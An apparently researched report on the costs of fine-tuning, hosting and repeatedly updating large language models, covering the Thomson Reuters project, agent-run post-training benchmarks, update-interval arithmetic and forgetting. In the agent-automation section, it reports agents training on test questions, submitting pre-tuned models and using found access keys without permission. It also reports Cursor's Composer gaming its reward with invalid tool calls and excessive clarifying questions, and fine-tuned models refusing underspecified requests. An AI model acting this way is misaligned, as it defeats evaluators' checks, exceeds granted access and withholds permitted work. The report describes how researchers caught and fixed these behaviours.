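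Large jobs, however, are cheaper on a rented cluster. Training K3 on 10 billion tokens would cost $325,500 at Fireworks' price. The same cluster would need about 15 hours at full speed, or $16,000 in rent, and would still be cheaper at a tenth of that speed. A project of this size may have to rent a cluster anyway, because Tinker trains only adapters, which have too little capacity to learn large amounts of new text.

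Services also decide which models their customers can train. In June 2026, about eight months after it opened, Tinker retired all the models it had launched with. Customers can download their adapters and run them elsewhere, but to keep updating an adapter, they have to find another provider for the old base model or start again on a new one.

A service's terms can also change the price of a small job. Together AI's *Pricing* lists a $4 minimum, refunds for failed jobs, and a separate per-minute charge for hosting the finished model.

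### Keeping a private copy running

Hosting can be the largest expense for a fully fine-tuned model, because the model needs dedicated chips. K3 runs well on two servers with eight B300s each. Running those 16 chips for a year takes 140,160 chip-hours. That costs about $1.5 million at $11 an hour, which is close to the market price, or $2.1 million at the $15 that Fireworks charges for a B300 without a long contract. The lower figure is more than 470 times the cost of training K3 on 100 million tokens.

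Whether the private copy is worth the money depends on how much people use it. Fireworks sells access to the ordinary K3 for $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. If users send eight tokens for every one they get back, the average price is $4.33 per million. At that price, $1.5 million buys about 350 billion tokens, enough for 1,400 employees to use a million each every working day for a year. A firm that uses much less than that pays much more per token for its private copy than it would for the ordinary K3.

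The reason is again idle time. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* calculates that a large cloud company, which pays $1.22 an hour to own and run an H200, can serve a trillion-parameter Kimi model for $0.32 to $0.39 per million tokens. This estimate assumes a steady stream of requests. With a tenth as many requests on the same machines, each token would cost ten times as much.

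A firm can lower the bill by turning the machines off when nobody is using them. By default, Fireworks shuts down a private copy after an hour without requests and doesn't charge for starting it again. A copy that ran for ten hours on each of 250 working days would cost $600,000 a year instead of $2.1 million, though the first user each morning would have to wait for the weights to load. Updates add to the cost if the firm runs the old and new versions side by side before switching. A week of overlap costs about $30,000 at $11 per chip-hour.

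### The Thomson Reuters project

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax databases and owns the Reuters news agency, has published an unusually full account of a large fine-tuning project. In August 2026 it launched Thomson, a model for legal, tax and news work. *Thomson*, the company's technical report (Chen, Parker and colleagues), describes how they built the main version from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and a smaller one from Qwen3.6-35B.

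The first stage changed how the Qwen model answers questions on contested political topics and took only 210 GPU-hours. The model then went through continued pretraining on data from a 200-billion-token set. Next were preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one, and two stages of reinforcement learning, much of it on legal research and accurate citation. Every stage updated all the model's weights.

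The final run took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in chip time. It used 87,842 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s, so the company paid at most $5.12 per GPU-hour. At Fireworks' list price of $13, the same hours would have cost $1.1 million. The last column below divides the $450,000 in proportion to GPU-hours.

| Stage | Chips | Days | GPU-hours | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 11.8 | 36,337 | $186,000 |
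| Preference training | 64 | 0.7 | 1,002 | $5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 240 | 2.7 | 15,360 | $79,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 256 | 5.7 | 35,144 | $180,000 |

Reinforcement learning took more than half of the chip time. In both of its stages, 32 of the chips ran only the models that scored the answers, at a cost of about $33,000.

The continued pretraining was also much less efficient than assumed in the earlier estimates. Training 17 billion active parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The chips could have done 14 times as much in the same time at their rated speed, so utilisation was about 7%, or 14% if the model went through the data twice. Chen and colleagues report 85%, but they may be measuring the share of time the chips were busy, including time spent moving data. Even a company with dozens of specialists can therefore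 use its chips much less efficiently than the developers of the largest models do.

The small version needed 35,207 GPU-hours, about 40% as many as the large one, although it has less than a tenth of the parameters. Its continued pretraining took four days on the same 128 chips, compared with twelve days for the large version.

SentiSense's *Thomson Reuters Debuts Proprietary LLM Thomson‑1 Built on Alibaba's Qwen Model* reports that Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million on the whole project over two years. That total covers staff, computing, pay for subject experts and outside vendors, and is roughly 90 times the cost of the final run. Building a model from scratch would cost far more. Jonathan Schwarz, who led the project, says in Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* that a billion dollars "might just produce something that is competitive".

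On the company's own collection of tests, the large model averaged 78.5%, compared with 73.0% for the Qwen model it started from and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The biggest gains were in political neutrality, which rose from 51.5% to 97.3%, and in handling long texts, which rose from 53.0% to 75.3%. The average for legal work rose less, from 73.3% to 78.4%, although the score on a public benchmark of legal tasks for AI agents rose from 70.6% to 85.7%. Coding, which the company didn't try to improve, fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. In a blind comparison, experts preferred Thomson's answer in 54% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 33%. But Thomson could search the company's legal databases and news feed, while GPT-5.6 Sol could search only the web, so the result compares the products more than the models.

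Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that its model, Thomson, would start in one feature of the legal assistant CoCounsel, which continues to use other companies' models where they do better. The feature, Tabular Analysis, can answer up to 100 questions about each of 10,000 documents, according to the company's product page. One job can require a million answers, so a moderate saving on each would add up quickly. SentiSense reports that the company hopes to save tens of millions of dollars a year.

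### What the rest of the $40 million bought

The company hasn't published a breakdown, but its technical report has enough detail for rough estimates. The technical team never exceeded three dozen people. If all of them worked for two years, at an assumed cost of $350,000 each per year, they would cost $25 million. The company never had more than 368 B200s. At $5.12 an hour each, using all of them for the three months from the first experiments on the large Qwen model to the finished versions would cost about $4 million. That would leave $11 million for experts, vendors and earlier computing. Any of these guesses could be wrong by a factor of two, but staff are probably the largest item.

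Before training, Thomson Reuters worked with the company DatologyAI to reduce a collection of more than 19 trillion tokens to the 200 billion it used. Software removed duplicates, damaged documents and anything that overlapped with the tests. A language model rewrote some of the rest, for example by turning a dense court opinion into a lesson with questions and answers. The rewritten text made up about a third of the final mixture, or some 67 billion tokens. At Fireworks' prices, generating that much would cost about $40,000 with a small open-weight model and $290,000 with a large one, not counting the text the model has to read first. Preparing a third of the data for one training stage could therefore cost more than the stage itself.

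The $40 million also leaves out what the company spent over decades writing and collecting its legal material. A firm without such an archive would have to license or write one, or make do with public documents.

Much of the computing went into experiments that produced models nobody will use. If Thomson Reuters rented all 368 chips for the whole three months, the final runs of both models used only about 15% of the chip-hours. Chen and colleagues ran short trials to find the learning rate for each model, and tested their choices of data on two 8-billion-parameter models. They tried LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter schedules to keep continued pretraining from damaging the model's other abilities, but after the later training stages, none of the resulting models was better than one that had skipped continued pretraining. They also developed a separate stage for long texts, then dropped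 it when other steps made it mostly unnecessary. Few of these experiments crashed, and the team had to pay for them to find out which recipe worked.

Hundreds of experts, by Thomson Reuters' count, were involved in the project, from the design of the training goals to the final tests. They corrected the model's answers to produce preference pairs, and rated more than 3,000 conversations in the blind comparison. They also prepared over 11,000 test items for 20 internal benchmarks. The company wanted its own tests because public ones may end up in a model's training data and rarely resemble a lawyer's daily work. If preparing each item, with its question, model answer and marking scheme, takes two hours at $100 an hour, the whole set would cost $2.2 million, five times as much as the final training run.

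A later update can reuse the tests, the data pipeline and most of the lessons, so it should cost much less than $40 million. Chen and colleagues expect to repeat the process in much less than three months. Even if an update took the same team and chips three months, staff would cost about $3 million and chips $4 million under the same assumptions. Experts would have to check the result, and some of the 11,000 items would need revision because laws change. This suggests that a serious update would cost a few million dollars, well above the $450,000 for the run.

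### How much of the work agents can do

AI agents can already do some of what the three dozen engineers did. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an agent a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100. The agent got no data or starting code and had to find a way to raise the model's score. The benchmark pairs each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice, making 28 jobs.

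In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own fine-tuned versions of the same models scored 51.1%. Some of the agent's gain was superficial, because the untrained models often failed by answering in the wrong format. Showing them a few examples in the prompt was enough to raise their score to 18.1%.

Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports a score of 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex program. The paper's own system reached 39.0% with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 31.7% in the Claude Code program. In eight months, agents have therefore gone from closing about a third of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions to closing more than 70% of it.

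TrainExplorer achieved its improvement by correcting two mistakes. Agents tended to stay with the first training method they chose, and they often changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell which change had helped. The system gives the agent a library of more than 300 research papers to choose methods from and allows it to change only one component per experiment. Other groups are training models directly to automate fine-tuning. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce large numbers of fine-tuning practice tasks.

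Agents do best where the goal is narrow and a program can check the answers. On a test of whether a model calls software tools correctly, *TrainExplorer* reached 92%, against 85% for the developers' versions. In creative writing it scored 35%, against their 70%. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they trained a separate model for each test, while the developers wanted one model that could do everything. But the agents also had fewer resources, since developers typically use thousands of GPU-hours for this stage. A furniture shop that wants its emails answered in a certain way has a narrow goal, and an agent may already be good enough for it. Thomson Reuters wanted broad improvement without losses elsewhere, which is harder.

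The agents are very cheap compared with engineers. Rank and colleagues paid $600 to $750 in model fees for Opus 4.6 to do all 28 jobs, or about $25 per job, plus up to $30 for the chip. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 lost nearly six of its ten hours when a run training a model to program on about 203,000 examples hit a time limit. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and trained again. The model's score on the programming test rose from 0 to 37%, and the agent's fees came to $4.62.

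The same mistake would be far more expensive on a very large model. Six hours cost less than $20 on one H100 but over $6,000 on the K3 cluster. Agents make experiments cheaper to design but not to run, and a team that can try more ideas may well spend more on chips. It can limit this spending by testing recipes on small models first, as Thomson Reuters did, although a recipe doesn't always work the same way at a larger size.

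Preparing data should get cheaper too, since most of it is programming and rewriting, and language models already do much of the rewriting. The cost of expert work will probably fall more slowly. In PostTrainBench, the agent is given a finished test, but in the Thomson project the experts spent much of their time on the test. Models already screen the test items for obvious mistakes and grade many of the answers, but someone has to decide what a good legal answer is before an agent can train towards it.

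Automation also makes checking more important, because a firm that relies only on the final score could pay for an improvement it didn't get. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions, submitting a model the developer had already fine-tuned, and generating data without permission using access keys they had found. The researchers used a language model to look for the first two, and gave any run it flagged the score of the untrained model.

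## How often an update is worth its cost

Cheaper training makes more frequent updates worthwhile, but in a simple model, making updates a hundred times cheaper justifies only ten times as many. Once training is cheap, the best interval between updates depends mostly on the cost of testing. A better base model can also make a fine-tuned one obsolete within months, which leaves less time to recover the cost of fine-tuning.

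### A simple model of the best interval

The trade-off is easiest to see in an illustration with round numbers. Each update costs C dollars and brings the model fully up to date. The model then ages, and the daily loss to its owner grows by d dollars every day: d on the first day, 2d on the second, and so on. If the owner updates every T days, the updates cost C/T a day and the loss averages about dT/2 a day. The average daily cost is therefore

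C/T + dT/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2C/d).

Suppose training costs $450,000, about as much as Thomson Reuters' final run, and the daily loss grows by $1,000 each day. The table compares this case with one where training costs a hundredth as much, with and without $45,000 of testing for each update.

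| Training cost per update | Testing cost per update | Best interval | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | none | 30 days | $30,000 |
| $4,500 | none | 3 days | $3,000 |
| $450,000 | $45,000 | 31 days | $31,500 |
| $4,500 | $45,000 | 10 days | $9,950 |

The interval shrinks only tenfold because each update has less to repair. After three days, the model is losing a tenth as much per day as it would after thirty, so an update has to be far cheaper to be worth making. The owner's spending on training also falls from $15,000 a day to $1,500.

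Testing lengthens the best interval between updates by only about a day and a half when training is expensive. With cheap training, however, testing makes up 91% of the cost of an update and more than triples the best interval. Even if training were free, the best interval would be nine and a half days, so the owner would have to make testing cheaper for more frequent updates to be worthwhile.

C should include everything the owner pays for again at each update, such as staff time and expert checks. By the rough estimate given earlier, a serious update of Thomson Reuters' model might cost $4 million, which would make the best interval 89 days. The $40 million already spent on the project doesn't affect the best interval, because no later decision can recover it.

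Few owners know d precisely, but a moderate error adds little to the average cost. An estimate of d that is off by a factor of four leads the owner to update twice or half as often as is ideal, which raises the average cost by only 25%.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat a more general version of the problem, in which the loss can follow any path. They include staff time, data cleaning and the risk of deploying a new model in the cost of retraining. They then divide this cost by eN, where e is the cost of a mistake and N is the number of predictions the model makes in each period, so a heavily used model is worth updating more often. In the simple model, four times as much use makes d four times as large and halves the interval between updates.

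A small firm with cheap updates can end up on the same schedule as a large one. If a furniture shop's daily loss grows by $1 a day and an update costs $500, the shop should update about once a month, as should the owner with the $450,000 run.

Regol and colleagues also criticize the common practice of retraining whenever software detects a change in the data. The practice ignores cost, so it leads to far too many updates when retraining is expensive. Their method forecasts how well the current model and a retrained one would perform, and accounts for the forecast's uncertainty. It beat the existing methods on seven datasets, but these were classification tasks, and nobody seems to have tried it on a very large language model.

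### What goes out of date

A model's facts are already several months old when the model is released. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of 16 February, and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a cutoff of 30 April. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was about eight months. These dates come from *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which also measures how much models know about each month.

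Researchers wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026, and had models answer them without documents or web access. Most models were less accurate on the more recent facts. The researchers then asked four of the models to recall the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies. GPT-5.6 Sol was right or nearly right about 87% of the results published before its knowledge began to fade, but only 31% of those published after it had faded.

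An older model, which could not have known any of the results, also did worse on the later ones, so they were probably harder to guess. After subtracting this effect, Sol declined by 47 percentage points and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by 16. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B showed no significant net decline, but they had recalled only 40% and 21% of the earlier results.

A model's knowledge can fade suddenly or gradually. On the multiple-choice questions, Haiku 4.5 fell from 37% to 27% in a single month, where guessing would score 25%, while Haiku 5.5 declined over eight months. In medicine, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) finds that accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as guidelines get more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. This is likely because newer guidelines appear less often in the training text.

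The medical result suggests that an update won't bring a model fully up to date, because the model learns the latest facts least well. In the simple model, this adds a constant daily loss that no update removes, so it raises the total cost without changing the best interval between updates. A sudden change does affect the schedule. If a tax law takes effect on 1 January, the owner of a tax assistant should update it for that date, even if the formula gives a different one.

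Users' habits change too. Cursor replaces the tasks in its internal benchmark, CursorBench, as people use the product differently. By the third version, the typical task was more than twice as large as in the first. Cursor also reports that developers increasingly use the product to handle long-running commands, monitor experiments and analyze data. A model trained on last year's requests would be less suited to this year's, even if it had lost none of its abilities.

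A model can also lose value because its rivals improve. On Epoch AI's index of model capability, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead lasted just over three months. In the first half of 2026, the lead changed four times, at intervals of four to seven weeks, according to Epoch AI's list of releases. The leads are often smaller than the margin of error, so the pace matters more than the exact dates. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning.

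None of these measurements gives d in dollars, so a firm would have to estimate it from its own corrections, complaints and lost customers.

### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor's live training cycle takes about five hours, far less than the interval recommended in the illustration. Cursor turns billions of tokens of users' interactions into rewards, based on signs such as whether users keep an edit or send an annoyed reply, and uses the rewards to adjust the weights. It then runs tests, including CursorBench, to check that the new checkpoint is no worse than the old one. If the checkpoint passes, Cursor ships it to users of Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model, so they can get several new versions in a day.

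For Composer 1.5, Cursor gave the updated model and the previous one to different groups of users. With the updated model, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give a margin of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, so they don't show that the model became better at programming in general.

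Cursor's short update cycle is only partly a response to ageing. If the daily loss grew by $1,000 a day, five hours would be the best interval only if each update cost about $22. By the earlier estimate, the arithmetic for one billion training tokens costs about $400 on a model like Kimi K2. But Cursor's updates are meant to improve the model beyond its previous best as well as restore lost value, so they are more like steps in one long training run. Cursor also wants the training data to come from the same model it is training, or nearly the same one, because older data would make an already noisy signal less reliable and increase the risk of over-optimizing for the reward.

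Cursor's model, Composer, twice learned to exploit the reward. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other exploit was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so the model couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor found the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

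Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because users want their work done and will react if it isn't. The researchers acknowledge that this is true only if the reward captures what users want. In both cases the reward didn't, and Cursor had to correct it. Fast updates speed up such corrections, but they can also bring a new exploit to users within hours.

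Live training is still inefficient. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the chips sit idle for long periods between updates because training has to wait for fresh responses. Each user request also produces only one attempt, while simulated training can compare 16 or 128 attempts at the same task. Poor attempts waste a real user's time, so the model has to be good before live training can begin. Cursor therefore uses live training to refine a model it has already trained on simulated tasks.

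The interval between updates will probably have to get longer. Cursor now usually gets a user's response within an hour of a suggested edit. If agents work alone for several hours, responses will come later and be fewer, although each will cover a complete piece of work. Cassano expects to lengthen the interval for this reason. Cheaper chips wouldn't help, because the delay comes from waiting for users to respond.

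### Sending only the changed weights

Fast updates would be difficult if Cursor had to copy the whole model every time. During Composer 2's training, it would have had to send about a terabyte to several distant clusters after every step. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, that would take over 13 minutes, about as long as the slowest training steps.

Cursor instead sends only the differences from the previous version. It reports that these compress to "a handful of gigabytes" for the trillion-parameter model, although training may change every parameter. Dzhulgakov gave Sequoia Capital a larger figure of about 50 GB, roughly a twentieth of the full model's size. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and the servers stop for about 30 seconds to load the new weights. Cursor uses the same method for its live updates.

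The files are small because of rounding. The training program adds tiny changes to a precise master copy of the weights and then rounds it to 16 bits. A 16-bit weight changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that most updates in reinforcement learning are too small for that. At a typical learning rate, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008 to change its rounded value, which would take about 26 steps in the same direction.

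In experiments on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same after each step, even though nearly all the weights had received a gradient. The program can therefore send only the changed positions and their new values, and the receiving machine overwrites just those weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB, and the result is bit-for-bit identical to a full copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports similar reductions, of 60 to 101 times, on models of up to 671 billion parameters.

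Updates are harder to compress when they are less frequent, because small changes add up in the master copy until they change the rounded weights. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier research in which 5 to 30% of parameters had changed by the end of reinforcement learning. They also note that supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher learning rates, which would change more weights at each step.

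Compression makes an update faster to deliver, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed for training or the work of testing.

### Updating without training

An owner can change a prompt or a document that the software retrieves within minutes and at almost no cost. In the simple model, C is then close to zero, so the best time to update is as soon as something changes. Few other methods work as well for facts that change often.

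*FinCutBench* offers some support for relying on documents. It gave the same four models recent financial results and company guidance, and asked them to forecast the next quarter's earnings. The forecasts got worse in the later period, but the older model's did too, and none of the differences in forecasting error was significant. GPT-5.6 Sol's much weaker memory of the later results therefore made no clear difference when it had documents to use.

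However, a model may fail to use what it retrieves correctly. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a business software company whose programming framework hardly appears in public text. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests. The best commercial models passed around 60% when run as agents with tools, but took about two minutes per answer. That may be acceptable for a large task, but not for a programmer who wants help with the next few lines. C3 AI now uses its own fine-tuned model, Narwhal, for documentation, customer support and coding in its framework, and other companies' models for other work. The test results come from C3 AI itself and don't include a score for Narwhal.

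Prompts have a similar limit. Cassano says that some of Cursor's tools behave in ways that are hard to describe briefly, and that training can teach the model to use them without a description. Dzhulgakov, whose company, Fireworks, sells fine-tuning, recommends starting with prompts and moving to fine-tuning when prompts stop helping.

Retrieval also costs money every time someone uses it. Fireworks charges $3 per million input tokens for Kimi K3, so adding 10,000 tokens of documents to a question costs three cents. At a thousand questions a month, that comes to $30, much less than almost any update. At a million, it comes to $30,000, and training might be cheaper if the information stays valid for several months. Lorica similarly recommends retrieval for information that changes or is too large to put into the weights, and further training for behavior and knowledge that public text covers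 poorly.

### When a better base model arrives

A fine-tuned model gets most of its ability from its base model. When a stronger base model comes out, it may match the old fine-tuned model without any fine-tuning, or do much better with it. To fine-tune the new model, the owner has to repeat the training, because neither the old model's changed weights nor its adapter fits the new one. C3 AI has done this repeatedly as better open-weight models appeared, and Narwhal is in its fifth generation.

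The Kimi models show how quickly a base model can fall behind. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, K2.6 scored 151 in April, and K3 scored 157 in July. Cursor still used K2.5 as the base for Composer 2.5 in May, a month after K2.6 came out, which makes sense if training had already begun. An owner doesn't have to follow every release, but by the time a team finished a long project started on K2.5 in January, anyone could have downloaded a considerably better model.

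Replacing the base model shortens the time an update has to pay for itself. In the illustration with a 30-day interval, each update removes a daily loss of $30,000, so it recovers its $450,000 cost in 15 days. The owner loses a third of that money if they switch to a new base model after ten days. In general, an update made at the best interval takes half that interval to pay for itself, so the last update before a planned switch is often not worth making.

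The effect is more serious for a larger project. The table shows how much a fine-tuned model must save each day, compared with the base model, to recover its cost before a replacement arrives. The shorter periods are the average time between Kimi releases in 2026 and the time from K2.5 to K3.

| Time until replacement | Daily saving to recover $450,000 | Daily saving to recover $4 million |
|---|---|---|
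| 365 days | $1,200 | $11,000 |
| 170 days | $2,600 | $23,500 |
| 57 days | $7,900 | $70,200 |

Savings on this scale require heavy use, and a specialized model may handle only a small part of a product's work. Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told Lorica that the company's model accounts for about 5 to 10% of the computation used to answer requests in CoCounsel. The model can still pay for itself because it is used mainly to review large collections of documents.

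The owner can still reuse the tests and data, as in any later update, so a replacement should cost much less than the original project. This is a reason to spend more on tests and data than on the weights, which don't last.

An owner can also build its own base model. Together with SpaceXAI, Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total computation. 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the model has more than 1.5 trillion parameters and that its pretraining used over 100,000 GPUs. SpaceX had just announced that it was buying Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor could decide when to replace its own base model, but few companies could pay to train one, and rivals' models would still improve.

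### How often laboratories release new models

Leading laboratories release a new version about every two months. The table covers January to early September 2026. Its release dates come from Epoch AI, except those for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from Li and colleagues.

| Company | Releases | Average interval | Shortest and longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol, 6 Astra | 53 days | 28 and 77 days |
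| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 | 56 days | 42 and 70 days |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 56 days | 43 and 75 days |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, K2.6, K2.7 Code, K3 | 57 days | 34 and 83 days |
| Z.ai | GLM-5, 5.1, 5.2 | 63 days | 55 and 70 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.8 Flash | 65 days | 43 and 89 days |

These averages depend on which models are counted. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 and two Sonnet models in this period, for example, and Google's row mixes a large model with smaller ones. Still, the intervals are similar for companies with very different budgets, which suggests that computing costs alone don't determine them. Competition may also affect them, since a company that waits much longer than its rivals spends more time behind them. The time needed to train, test and prepare a release may matter too.

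You can't tell from a version number how much of a model is new. Composer 2.5 is closer to a fine-tuning update, because it shares a base with Composer 2. Kimi K3 is a new model with nearly three times as many parameters as K2.5, and it took far more computation.

Cursor released its own models about as often. *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?* dates the first Composer to October 2025, version 1.5 to February 2026 and version 2 to March. Version 2.5 followed in May. The simple model gives a rough idea of what would justify this pace. Suppose Composer 2.5 cost $35 million in computing, as estimated earlier, and two months was the best interval. The loss from keeping the old version would then have reached about $1.2 million a day by the end of the two months. Cursor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in February, or $5.5 million a day, so the release would make sense if falling two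 months behind put more than a fifth of revenue at risk. That is a lot, but not absurd for a company whose customers can switch to another model from a menu.

### Starting from a nearer checkpoint

A firm might reduce the cost of an update by starting from a checkpoint that somebody has already trained for similar work. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM eBay*, propose a marketplace for such checkpoints and test whether a closer match takes less training. They measured closeness by writing style. For each of three models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, they prepared 12 starting checkpoints and counted the training steps needed to reach the target style. The number of steps rose steadily as the starting style got further from the target. They estimated that even a perfect match would have needed about 50 steps.

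A simulated market produced the most striking result, a saving of 72.4% compared with starting from the base model. In the experiment with real training, the researchers offered eight LoRA adapters for each of two small models and chose one for each of three tasks, such as writing business emails. Their marketplace checks the style of a model's output instead of relying on the seller's description. Training from the adapters it chose took 366 steps on average, 8.5% fewer than the 400 needed when choosing by descriptions alone (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 15.9%). Training from the best adapter in each case would have taken about 351 steps, so perfect information would have saved 12% compared with descriptions alone.

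These figures compare two ways of choosing a checkpoint, so they don't show how much real training a nearby checkpoint saves compared with the base model. Shen and colleagues treat the measured saving as the better evidence of practical benefit. It is also unclear whether closeness in style would help a firm that wants to add facts or skills, or whether the result holds for a very large model.

Even a large saving on training would have a limited effect on how often a firm should update if testing makes up most of the cost. In the illustration with $4,500 of training and $45,000 of testing, a 72.4% discount on training would shorten the best interval between updates by only about eight hours. If testing cost nothing, the same discount would nearly halve the interval, while the measured 8.5% saving would shorten it by about 4%.

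The checkpoints in a market also can't be reused when the base model changes, and Shen and colleagues had to treat their two base models as separate markets. For a firm that updates regularly, the nearest checkpoint is usually its own previous version, which is free but carries over any forgetting from earlier rounds.

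## What a model loses when it is updated repeatedly

When an owner trains each new version of a model on top of the last, the model can gradually lose old abilities. Mixing older text into the training prevents most of the loss and adds little to the cost, although nearly all the evidence comes from models with less than a tenth of Kimi K2's parameters.

### How new training damages old abilities

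The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that helps with one task can harm another. Let g_new be the gradient of the model's error on the new data, and g_old the gradient of its error on the old data. Training moves the weights by −η g_new, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the error on the old data changes by about

−η (g_old · g_new).

The old error also falls when the two gradients point in similar directions, but it rises when they conflict. The training program never calculates g_old, because the batch contains no old data, so nothing in training corrects the increase.

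Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones, which adds a pull toward lower error on the old tasks. If the old examples have weight λ, the change in the old error gains a second term, −ηλ|g_old|², which is never positive. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this term in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* and test replay on Mistral 7B. They collected 23 prompts that the model answered correctly, then trained an adapter to label the sentiment of a text with a code. After 128 updates, the model gave the same answer to only 5% of the prompts. With one old example for every nine new ones, it kept 98% of its answers and learned the new task just as well. With replay, it kept 74% on a stricter test of 120 other prompts, so replay doesn't protect everything. Both tests required the exact original answer, so they also counted a change of form as a loss.

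A model can stop showing an ability long before losing it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on text that avoided some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their internal representations of the rules deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. An ability that a model stops showing after a short update may therefore be quick to restore.

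### Losses that ordinary tests miss

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others scores the same as before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, instead counted the questions a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and subtracted the number expected from guessing. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with the largest losses in knowledge and culture. This is much less forgetting than most laboratory experiments find, probably because professional developers choose and mix their data more carefully.

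Users also notice more than a model's knowledge. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Thomson Reuters, ran 28 benchmarks on seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters after legal or medical training. The largest Qwen model, trained on legal data, gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge test but lost 16.4% on tests in other languages. Gemma models trained on legal examples wrote answers 39% shorter and often refused requests that left out some detail. A law firm might welcome shorter answers, but it would have to test for all these effects to know what it had changed.

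### Adapters learn less and forget less

The early evidence on adapters comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They searched for the best learning rate for each method, then trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical web pages. They measured the new skill with programming or arithmetic problems, and old abilities with three tests of common sense and school science.

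| Training | New skill | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Code, full fine-tuning | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Code, rank-256 adapter | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics, full fine-tuning | 29.3% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics, rank-256 adapter | 20.3% | 61.6% |

The code adapter retained seven points more of the old abilities than full fine-tuning did, but it needed all 20 billion tokens to match what full fine-tuning had learned from 4 billion. In mathematics, the adapter learned much less and prevented almost no forgetting. The mathematical pages were mostly ordinary English, so even full fine-tuning on them caused little forgetting. Adapters did best on a much smaller set of programming questions and answers, where a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning and forgot less.

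Later work makes this protection look less dependable. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirms that adapters forget less even when they fit the new task equally well, but finds that they can forget more at high learning rates. Thomson Reuters also found that adapters didn't stop continued pretraining from weakening its model's other abilities.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

In most direct comparisons, reinforcement learning does much less damage than supervised training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time, then tested them on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. The examples for supervised training came from a larger Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two largest models, and a negative loss is an improvement.

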